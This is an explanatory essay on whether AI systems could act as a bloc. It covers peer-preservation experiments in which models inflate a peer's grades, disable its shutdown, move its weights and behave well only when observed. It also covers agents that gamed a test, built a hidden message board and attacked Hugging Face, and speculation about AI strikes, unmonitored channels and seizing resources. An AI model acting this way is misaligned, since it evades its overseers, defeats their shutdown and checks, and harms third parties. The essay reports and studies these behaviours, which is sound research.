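In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would disobey its instructions to protect another AI system, which they call peer-preservation. This is closer to solidarity than choosing a résumé, which requires no sacrifice from the model. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

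The scenarios take place at a fictional AI company. The model either grades another agent's work or manages the files on a server that holds the other agent's weights. If it does the job faithfully, the other agent will be shut down or deleted. No instruction mentions protecting anyone. The model learns about its history with the other agent from a company document or a memory summary, which includes a trust score out of 10.

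The peer's history is the main control. A "good" peer has cooperated and has a score of 9.5, a "neutral" one has 5.2, and a "bad" one has been uncooperative and has 2.1. These conditions vary how the peer behaved but not who built it, so they cannot show whether a model also protects other developers' models. A test for a single AI bloc would need to vary the developer, because models that protected only those from their own company would form several camps.

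The team counted four kinds of misconduct: inflating a peer's grades, disabling a peer's shutdown, moving a peer's weights to safety, and behaving properly only when apparently observed. Every model did some of this, and did more of it for cooperative peers, though even bad peers received some protection. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical, arguing that the peer deserved an appeal and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it.

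Kahn also raises the objection that the wording of the prompts may explain the results. Researchers at Google DeepMind had traced earlier cases of models protecting themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost vanished. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

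A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), supports the main result with reservations about its size. It covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer. In most scenarios, models again protected a peer more when their relationship with it was better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also failed to reproduce its published figures when it reran Gemini 3 Flash on its own unchanged setup. The model behind Google's service may have changed, so the 99.7% is best read as a result for one model at one time.

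### Solidarity, imitation or aversion to harm

Song told Kahn that her team does not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other systems. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers as also mentioning a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

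Imitation is a plausible explanation, because human writing is full of people who cover for colleagues, and models pick up group bias from it. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models with only basic training favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, as did some that developers had trained further. A model that reads about a trusted partner and an imminent shutdown may continue the story the way such stories usually go. Loyalty that began as imitation could still have real effects if models acted on it in real companies. The original team also tested a file-management scenario in software that businesses use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently moved a peer's weights there too.

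Imitation and aversion to harm, unlike class loyalty, give a model little reason to treat an AI colleague better than a human one. The replication tested this by keeping the working history the same but replacing the AI peer with a human employee, whom the company would fire if the model gave a low score. Across the four models tested, protection did not differ significantly between humans and AI agents. A separate check of the models' reports found that they described the human as a person in at least 99.8% of runs.

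This is the strongest evidence in any of these experiments against loyalty among AI systems. The replication concludes that the behaviour does not seem to reflect a loyalty specific to AI, and suggests that models may instead attribute too much moral standing to other agents. However, a test with 50 runs per condition can miss a modest difference. The test also never made a model choose between an AI agent and a human, so a model that protected either one when it alone was in danger could still choose the AI when only one could be saved.

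The replication used another model to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in runs where it moved a peer's weights or otherwise broke the rules. In 99% of those runs, the reasoning acknowledged a conflict with the instructions and justified going ahead, so confusion does not explain the behaviour well. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute who was not involved in the original experiments, nonetheless thinks solidarity is the wrong word. *AI models deceive protect their own kind* quotes him telling WIRED that the idea is "a bit too anthropomorphic" and that models are "just doing weird things".

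Models protect themselves more when they know that a peer exists, which is still a little hard to explain by a general aversion to harm. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without, according to Kahn. Rundong Yang (2026), in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment, where mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the original experiment, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned partly that its peer would lose a partner. The model may have counted its own shutdown as a harm to the peer, or the mention of a partner may have led it to treat a routine task as a story about friendship. Neither experiment included a human partner for comparison, so the effect may have nothing to do with the peer being an AI.

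The behaviour also varies too much between models to look like a settled trait of AI systems. Of Yang's four models, some secretly overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle and some complied. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the replication found that larger models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones. More room to reason made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the total amount of misconduct hardly changed between stages of training, but the model moved weights less often and more often behaved differently under observation. A developer who tested only for moved weights would therefore have wrongly concluded that training was reducing misconduct overall.

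## How AI systems could act together

AI systems with a common interest could still fail to act on it because of the collective action problem, in which all members of a group would gain from acting together, but each gains more by leaving the effort to others.

Suppose 1,000 agents work for one company, and each would gain 10 units of whatever it values if the company promised never to delete a model without a hearing. They could win the promise by refusing to work, but each agent that refuses risks being retrained, which amounts to a loss of 1 unit. If all of them refuse, they are certain to succeed, and each ends up 9 units better off. But each refusal raises the chance of success by only a thousandth, which is worth 0.01 units to the agent that refuses, far less than the 1 unit it loses. An agent that cares only about its own outcome will therefore keep working and leave the refusing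 to others, and if they all do this, none gets the promise.

The result is different for an agent that cares equally about all 1,000, because it counts the benefit to each of them. It values its refusal at 10, so it joins. Systems that share an impersonal goal, such as proving more theorems, would be in much the same position. They would hardly have a collective action problem, though they would still need to find each other and agree on what to do.

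Self-interested people get around the problem by rewarding those who join, punishing those who don't, or making promises that bind only if enough others make them too. All these methods depend on knowing who has joined. AI systems would therefore need a communication channel that their owners don't control or don't watch, and some reason to believe the messages on it.

### From strikes to taxes

Goldstein describes how AI systems might progress from small joint actions to something like a government. They could begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool resources for projects that benefit them all, vote on joint decisions, protect one another, and finally collect taxes. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

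A strike needs the least organisation. The agents have to agree on a demand and stop work at about the same time, and they have to be hard to replace. A factory owner who sacks the workforce must find and train another one, but a company can close an agent's session and open a new one within minutes, or switch to a rival developer's model. A strike would be harder to break if the refusal came from the model's training rather than from an agreement among running copies, because every new copy would also refuse. The developer would then have to retrain the model or bring back an older version, and would probably regard the refusal as a fault in its product.

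Goldstein's example of a shared project is research on AI capabilities, which could benefit AI systems in general. The agents would need money or computing time of their own to contribute. Free-riding would be a serious problem, since contributors could not easily keep the results from systems that contributed nothing. Capabilities research also tends to produce a better model, which then replaces the ones that contributed to it. Contributing would make sense for a system that could use the results to upgrade itself, or one that cared how its successors fared.

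Goldstein suggests that AI systems could make joint decisions by adding up their preferences through online polls. Any vote needs a list of voters, which is hard to draw up for a population that can copy itself. If every running copy has a vote, whoever pays for the most copies wins, and that could easily be a human company. One vote per model would avoid this, but then somebody has to decide whether a lightly retrained version counts as a new model. The losing side also has to accept the result. Goldstein suggests that AI systems could use cyberattacks to punish those that didn't comply, but the attacks would also harm whoever owned the machines.

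The next step is mutual protection. AI systems would raise money for a police force to defend ordinary AIs against rogue humans and rogue AIs, and the force might grow until it could hold off a small state. Free-riding is less of a problem here, because the force can decline to defend anyone who hasn't paid. But this step requires machines that no owner can turn off and some means of force, and governments rarely tolerate a rival police force on their territory. Taxes come last because they depend on the threat of that force. They would largely solve the free-rider problem for everything else, since every AI system would have to pay.

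Goldstein thinks a very large AI corporation might protect the interests of AI systems and become powerful enough to rival a state. It would already have managers to make decisions, so it would not have to settle who gets a vote. He also argues that AI systems could fight without a government, as loosely coordinated guerrillas do.

The hardest part of the main route seems to be the middle. Agents can strike, and even vote, while they are still property, but they can't protect themselves until they have stopped being property in practice. An owner who notices a strike or a vote can respond before the agents are able to prevent it. The route therefore seems to work only if owners fail to notice or depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

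### How many copies there could be

How much a group of AI systems could do depends partly on its size. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a rough estimate on his blog, Cold Takes, of how many copies of a human-level system could run. He assumed that training the first such system would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

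About 300 million copies of an AI system would equal 6% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at 5 billion. He expects the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run on less of it.

The inputs are adjusted figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing advanced AI would need. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using that estimate with the same training cost lowers the answer to about 30 million copies. A reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the AI. Karnofsky replied that a developer that could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had worked.

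Companies run far fewer agents today. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at a time on its most-used internal platform, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The two numbers measure different things, because Karnofsky estimated how many human-level copies a developer could run if it used all that computing power for nothing else, while Anthropic counted the agents at work on one internal platform and left out whatever its customers run.

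Karnofsky's estimate also assumes that the copies would cooperate, because he wanted to ask what would follow if they did. When a reader asked why AI systems should coordinate, he replied that he didn't think there was a clear answer, but that coordination seemed at least reasonably likely if developers built them all by very similar processes. The number of copies counts against cooperation, because larger groups usually have a worse collective action problem. In the strike example, each of 300 million self-interested agents would add a three-hundred-millionth to the chance of success, so it would have even less reason to take part.

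### Agreements that people could not join

A group that can't force its members to keep their promises has to rely on trust. Some writers expect AI systems to be much better at establishing trust than people are. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes one version of this argument. Somebody buying a used car has to judge the seller by manner and reputation, but an AI system might be able to inspect another system's mind and check whether it intends to cheat. If a system's workings were too tangled for others to read, it might redesign itself to be legible.

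The supplement also suggests that two systems with different goals could jointly oversee the building of a successor that would pursue a compromise between those goals. Both would examine its design before it took over. This would get around the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later have reason to break it. After the handover, neither of the original systems would need to trust the other, because the successor itself would want to carry out the bargain.

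According to the supplement, people could not join such a deal because they could neither propose a trustworthy design nor tell an honest proposal from a dishonest one. AI systems might then respect each other's property while taking ours. The supplement compares this to a farmer collecting eggs from his hens, which nobody regards as theft. It leaves open whether there will be several AI systems of comparable power, since one might dominate the rest.

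Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this kind of argument in a reply to Karnofsky. He found it unclear why systems with different owners would be transparent to one another, but obvious that each owner would use every available tool to look inside its own systems. He expected AI to do much of that oversight, and to do it quite effectively. He also pointed out that the methods AI systems could use to build trust would generally help their overseers too. For example, if the systems conspire by email, an overseer can read the emails, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Kulveit therefore doubted that AI systems could easily trust each other in a world where people find it hard to align them.

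Kulveit's reply is convincing for rival companies that keep their models secret, if their tools for looking inside a model work. A very capable system might learn to mislead those tools while other AI systems could still understand it. The reply is also less convincing for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can examine, including another copy of the model, and for a single developer's agents, which have no rival owners to keep them apart. If Kulveit is right, a bloc of all AI systems is unlikely, but a bloc of one company's copies is still possible. He did not think this made the world safe, and was more worried about an economy of companies, states and AI systems that nobody knows how to align with human interests.

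### Moltbook

In January 2026, a large number of AI agents began talking publicly on Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where agents post and people are supposed only to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that activates them at intervals to read and write. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that they soon founded a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

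Most posts were much duller. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from the first five days and had GPT-5.2 sort them by topic:

| Topic | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Socialising, such as greetings | 32.4% |
| General opinions and philosophy | 20.3% |
| Technology | 11.8% |
| The agent's own identity | 11.1% |
| Promotion of projects | 10.0% |
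| Tokens, trading and other economic topics | 9.0% |
| Spam | 3.4% |
| Politics | 1.4% |
| Other | 0.6% |

The posts with the most upvotes were dominated by agents proclaiming themselves king and by advertisements for cryptocurrencies, sometimes combined.

A single agent wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts that could be mistaken for the work of an AI bloc. The posts were built around slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans" and often appeared less than ten seconds apart. They make up about a tenth of the collection and outnumber the posts in the spam and politics categories combined by more than two to one, so many of them must have been sorted under other topics. The table is therefore a poor guide to what agents in general wanted to talk about.

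The agents also didn't talk to each other very much. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 122,438 posts and found mostly neutral language and a sparse network in which a few agents attracted much of the attention. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated in about 1% of cases, compared with the usual 20% to 30% on human social networks.

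It is unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent.

Li tried to separate human steering from the agents' own behaviour by looking at when the agents posted. OpenClaw agents were supposed to check Moltbook every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, and a person telling it to post would make them less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, which gives zero for perfectly regular posting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and the remaining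 29.9% as ambiguous.

A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and when it reopened on 3 February, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, about a sevenfold drop. This suggests that such posts had depended on people's efforts. Li also traced six viral themes, including the manifestos and claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

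These results are less solid than they appear. Li writes in one place that human-steered agents came back first after the shutdown, and in another that the automatic ones did. Li also writes that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the dates and times in the paper add up to about 68. All six themes became less common after the restart, so some of the decline in anti-human posts may have come from fading novelty.

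Changes in Moltbook's instructions to its agents could also distort the timing method's results. *Form Without Function* (2026) compares archived versions of these instructions and finds that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks of data, the site switched from telling agents to check every four hours to telling them to check every 30 minutes. An agent that obeyed both versions perfectly could have looked irregular over the whole period, and Li might have counted it as human-influenced.

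Regular posting would not show much independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's personality, beliefs and rules for posting, although some owners leave the agent more latitude than others. A person could therefore tell an agent once to be hostile to humans, and it would keep posting manifestos regularly without further instruction. The site's rules also had a large influence. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, activity fell by 88%, according to *Form Without Function*.

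Moltbook clearly met only one of the four conditions for a bloc, recognition, because many onlookers treated the agents as a side. The slogans are weak evidence of a common interest because one agent or its owner can produce thousands of them. Upvotes affected which posts were visible but didn't commit any agent to a course of action. Some agents had cryptocurrency wallets, but people owned the agents, and the site's operators could stop the gathering. The clearest coordination Li found was among four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in an early sample, often within seconds of each other. Li attributes this to people running scripts.

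### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated with one another on a large scale and without permission. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents’ actions and reasoning.

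OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures skill at exploiting software flaws. The company intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. Roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used, and one left a message there asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in around five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

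As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours they had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they put most of their joint effort into fooling it. Wijk and colleagues infer that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents' existing cheat would have been enough.

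In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This makes the incident look less like a rebellion, though it still harmed Hugging Face.

The agents became surprisingly organised. One of them became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of the assignments they received. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

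They also adopted rules for sharing things, with owners, holds and vetoes. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but was not supposed to replace the file. It looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown for vetoes, and restored the file when none came. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object, heard nothing, and went ahead.

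After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for checking signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages during the period under investigation. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature can show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender is honest, so it reveals much less than the mind-reading that *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* describes.

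The agents faced a collective action problem, because some experiments would give the group useful information but could ruin the result of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were near the end of their budgets and so had little to lose, and the recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent noted that it would gain nothing from helping but went ahead because it would be altruistic. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments prepared its own version, then deleted it minutes before submitting its answer because it had decided that the risk to its own task was too great.

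Cooperation was unusually easy in this setting. Nothing suggests that one agent's success would have lowered another's score, so they were not competing the way a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent would. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, which may explain how they understood each other's very terse messages. A researcher also told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions.

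Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The investigators mention a general inclination to help "peers" as one reason. This resembles the peer-preservation experiments and is open to the same doubt, because the board had no human colleagues whom the agents could have helped instead. A comment under Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, offers a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and communicating with others was useful for that. A LessWrong discussion of the investigation quotes one agent that decided not to participate after concluding that the activity was malicious.

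The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, do most of the analysis. They warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the attacking agents coordinated, and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

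The incident met the condition of deciding together much more clearly than Moltbook did. Hundreds of agents changed what they were doing because of other agents' plans, assignments and objections. They also shared a narrow interest in getting past the same scorer. The investigation doesn't describe any demand that would have outlasted the test or mattered to AI systems doing other work. The agents spoke of themselves as a collective, so they had some recognition of themselves as a group, but outsiders recognised the group only after it had done damage.

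The agents came closest to having resources of their own when they used other people's machines and accounts, but they controlled these only temporarily. Most of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. According to OpenAI, agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that. Agents had also been improvising message boards in training since May. OpenAI erased one on 6 July when it replaced the system that agents had been using to communicate, and by 8 July a new set of agents had started again from nothing.

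## How AI systems could become a separate economic power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's machines and accounts until somebody shut them out, but an economic bloc would need wealth that its members could keep. Predictions about such wealth can involve three claims: that AI systems will do most of the work, that they will control most of the capital (the machines, buildings and money that produce income), and that they will spend the proceeds on their own goals.

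AI systems would become a separate economic power only if they spent money on things no person had asked for and people could not stop them. Doing most of the work would not be enough, since tractors do most of the work on a modern farm and don't compete with the farmer for the harvest. Controlling capital would not be enough either. If software chose all of a pension fund's investments, it would control a great deal of money, but the returns would still go to the pensioners. That would change if the software spent some of the returns on, for example, computing time for a search for prime numbers, and the fund could not stop it. A single system doing this would be embezzling, and it would take many systems spending with some common purpose to form a bloc.

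### AI as property

An AI system can't legally own anything today, because it is somebody's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes how this affects a system that tries to trade.

Suppose an AI system agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time. The customer can take the design and withhold the computing time, since no court will enforce the contract. If the customer does provide it, the system's owner can take it. The owner can also forbid the deal, threaten to delete the system if it disobeys, or promise it a share of the proceeds and then break the promise. AI systems could therefore do all the work in an economy and make most of the decisions without having a legal claim to any of the income.

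One way around this is to put an AI system in charge of a company, because companies can already own property, make contracts and sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that the directors of a Delaware corporation must be human beings. But the rule would make little practical difference if a human board approved whatever an AI system proposed. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise a kind of company, the decentralised autonomous organisation, that can leave its governance to a "consensus algorithm". Some legal scholars argue that private agreements could already put software in control of a legal entity. The people who owned such a company could normally still close it and keep its assets, though they might not know enough about its business to tell when they should.

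### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for AI systems to run, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. They want to make it possible to tell which AI did what. Agents copy themselves, work in swarms with other developers' models and disappear when the job is done, so the victim of a fraud might not know whom to sue. An A-corp would give each cluster of agents a single legal identity.

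To set up an A-corp, a person puts money into it and enters their name in a register as its owner. The owner then gives an AI manager a private cryptographic key. Anything the manager signs with the key, such as a contract or a payment, legally counts as an act of the A-corp. The manager can issue limited passes to other agents. For example, one pass might let an agent read the accounts, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank or supplier can check a pass against the register almost instantly and doesn't need to know anything else about the agent. If the A-corp causes harm, the owner can normally lose only what they put in, as with an ordinary company. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to register in this way before doing significant business with the public.

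People would own every A-corp, so legally A-corps would not create an AI bloc. An owner could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. But until the owner stepped in, an AI manager with the key could spend the assets as it liked. Arbel and colleagues argue that managers would share power only with agents that have the same goals, because trusting the wrong agent could lose them the company's resources. A-corps that were careless about this would tend to run out of money. The survivors would each pursue a coherent set of goals, generally those of the AI systems at the top.

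In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues consider what would happen if those goals differed from the owner's. An owner who was happy with the profits might pay the AI systems a salary by letting them use some company assets for their own purposes. A-corps would then finance goals that no person had chosen. The owner could stop the salary at any time, so the AI systems would have resources of their own only once stopping it cost the owner more than paying it, for instance because nobody else could run the business.

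A-corps might also give some AI systems reasons to oppose others. A copy that escaped from its developer would have no registered company behind it, and sellers of computing power would rather deal with customers they could sue. A-corps that profited from orderly trade would have their own reasons to help stop it. But the register would also give AI-run companies a dependable way to make agreements with one another, which would be useful to a bloc.

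### Rights in their own name

Salib and Goldstein would go further and give advanced AI systems private-law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Each right depends on the others. Without property rights, a system's owner could confiscate its wages, and without the right to sue for harm, an offer from someone who may lawfully destroy the system is a threat. Salib and Goldstein mainly aim to make peace more rewarding than war, but the rights would also allow an AI system to own a fortune outright and spend it on its own goals, such as finding prime numbers.

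Rich AI systems would not necessarily form a bloc. Companies have had similar rights for centuries and own a great deal, yet they put much of their effort into competing with one another. AI systems with rights might not stay rich either, since a developer could train a newer model to undercut them.

Some of their money might also flow back to people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi points out that developers would need to recover their training costs from systems that were free to keep their wages, so they would have to train systems that wanted to pay them back. Assadi regards this as a commercial incentive to solve AI misalignment. It would be an incentive to make AI systems generous to their developers, but those systems would not need to care about anyone else.

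### What people could still sell

If AI systems had money to spend, people could earn some of it only while human work was still worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think people may remain better than AI at some tasks for longer than expected, since robots still struggle with jobs such as folding laundry. AI systems might also simply prefer a human for certain tasks. But Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to eventually become more efficient than people at every task AI systems value.

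People and AI systems could still trade even if the AI systems were better at every task. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a party that is worse at everything can still trade usefully by doing what it is least bad at. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It hires people to maintain its servers so that it can devote itself to the search.

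Suppose, for example, that in an hour an AI system can write 20 programs or, using a robot, make 10 repairs. A person can write 1 program or make 2 repairs in an hour. Both work ten hours a day, need ten repairs each per day to keep their equipment running, and want as many programs as they can get. Without trade, the AI system spends one hour on repairs and nine on programs, and the person spends five hours on each.

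In the time the AI system takes to make one repair, it could write 2 programs, while the person could write only half a program in the time they take to make one. Trading at any rate between half a program and 2 programs per repair leaves both of them better off. Suppose they agree on one program per repair. Each day, the person makes 20 repairs, the AI system writes 200 programs, and they trade 10 repairs for 10 programs.

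| | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 180 programs, 10 repairs | 5 programs, 10 repairs |
| With trade | 190 programs, 10 repairs | 10 programs, 10 repairs |

The person is far worse at both tasks but still ends up with twice as many programs. However, this result depends on the AI system having only ten hours in its day. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a real AI system would probably not be short of time, because it could copy itself.

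Suppose that running another copy, with its robot, costs $30 for a ten-hour day, and that the person needs $40 a day for food and shelter. The extra copy makes 100 repairs a day, so each repair costs the AI system 30 cents. The person makes 20 repairs a day and would have to charge $2 each to survive. The AI system will not pay more than 30 cents, so there is no price at which it gains and the person can live. At 30 cents a repair, the person would earn $6 a day, which could only supplement other income, such as a pension.

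Trade will therefore stop supporting people once running another copy costs less than a person needs to live, provided the copy is at least as productive as the person. If the copy is more productive, this happens at a higher running cost. In the example, one copy does as many repairs as five people, so a person could not earn a living from repairs if a copy cost less than $200 a day.

The cost of running a copy depends on what is scarce. In Salib and Goldstein's more hopeful case, computer chips are scarce, and people don't need chips to live. Hiring people then frees chips for more valuable work. If the chips that run one copy could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, each repair by that copy would cost the AI system at least $5, and a person could earn up to $100 a day. If energy is scarce instead, AI systems compete with people for something people need to survive. The AI system makes better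 use of each unit of energy, so it gains by doing the repairs itself. Salib and Goldstein warn that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

A shortage of chips would protect people's ability to live on wages only while it lasted, and high chip prices encourage manufacturers to make more. Data centres that bid for land and electricity can also make it harder to live on wages by raising the cost of living.

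Economic theory doesn't settle how far wages would fall. Salib and Goldstein mention the Baumol effect, in which work that is hard to speed up takes a growing share of the economy as everything else becomes cheaper. Farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century partly because they became so efficient, and human services might similarly gain share as AI makes other work more efficient. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* compares two scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh. In one, useful tasks can become complex without limit, and people keep their share of income, at least at first. In the other, complexity has a limit, so AI eventually automates every task and people's share collapses.

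### Whether AI systems would take human property

People who could no longer sell their labor might live on what they owned. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that AI systems would naturally form a coalition against people, argues that these systems would have good reasons not to take that property. He points out that society could easily confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80 but doesn't, partly because younger people would then wonder whether they were next. AI systems would have the same worry, since newer models will one day make them obsolete too.

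Assadi makes a similar argument about Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states could take it by amending the constitution, and would easily win a civil war if the Alaskans resisted. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the bigger deterrent is the damage to everyone's trust in property. People who fear confiscation stop working and investing, so there is little for the thief to buy. Assadi cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops from 1918 to 1921, before Lenin retreated from the policy.

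In Assadi's account, secure property is a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. It can work even if the parties don't like each other and one is much stronger. Unlike comparative advantage, it could also protect people who have nothing useful to sell and live entirely on their investments.

But the argument fails if the powerful can easily switch to a rule that suits them better. Assadi considers three such rules, under which property belongs only to a single superintelligence, only to beings with superhuman powers of coordination, or only to AI systems.

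He thinks a single dominant system is unlikely, because its software would have to improve explosively without many new chips or much outside data. He puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%. He expects AI systems to coordinate better than people but not perfectly, since they would still have secrets and find it hard to bind their future selves. Even an AI they designed together to enforce an agreement might contain a back door.

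Assadi adds that better coordination doesn't always lead to theft. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his property. The example is weaker than it looks because the seller can rely on courts and police that Amazon doesn't control, whereas AI systems might one day run both.

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems could disregard human property while still respecting each other's. In the online supplement to their book, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* illustrates this with a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, by running over a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people would end up with nearly all the real power, even though nobody could say when or how they would take it.

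The comparison is unfair to people in some ways, because mice can't understand a contract or complain when someone breaks it. Assadi cites Katja Grace's argument that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning pipes, and that people don't trade with them mainly because the two can't communicate. AI systems and people can communicate, but being able to make an agreement doesn't give the stronger side a reason to keep it. The mouse story is still a serious objection because people in the city could ignore the mice's property without trusting each other any less.

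### Drawing the line

The dispute therefore depends on whether AI systems could take human property and all be confident that the taking would stop there. This might be easier than the examples of the over-80s and Alaska suggest. Most people under 80 hope to live past 80, and Nevadans have no reason to think that Nevada is safer than Alaska. But AI systems won't become human, so if only AI systems could own property, none of them would need to fear ending up in the group that couldn't.

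A rule based on ability would be less stable. If the strongest systems took property from everyone below a certain level of ability, systems just above that level could lose theirs if it rose. Models close to obsolescence would therefore have good reason to defend human property, or at least to oppose that rule.

History suggests that such lines can hold. Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania, where British colonists dispossessed and largely destroyed the native population in the nineteenth century. The two groups shared no legal system, and according to Assadi there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. The United States also broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi argues that this hurt the United States, because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously. But the seizure doesn't seem to have made white Americans fear for their own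 land.

The historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, describes how the Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants could not recover what the imprisoned merchants owed them, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

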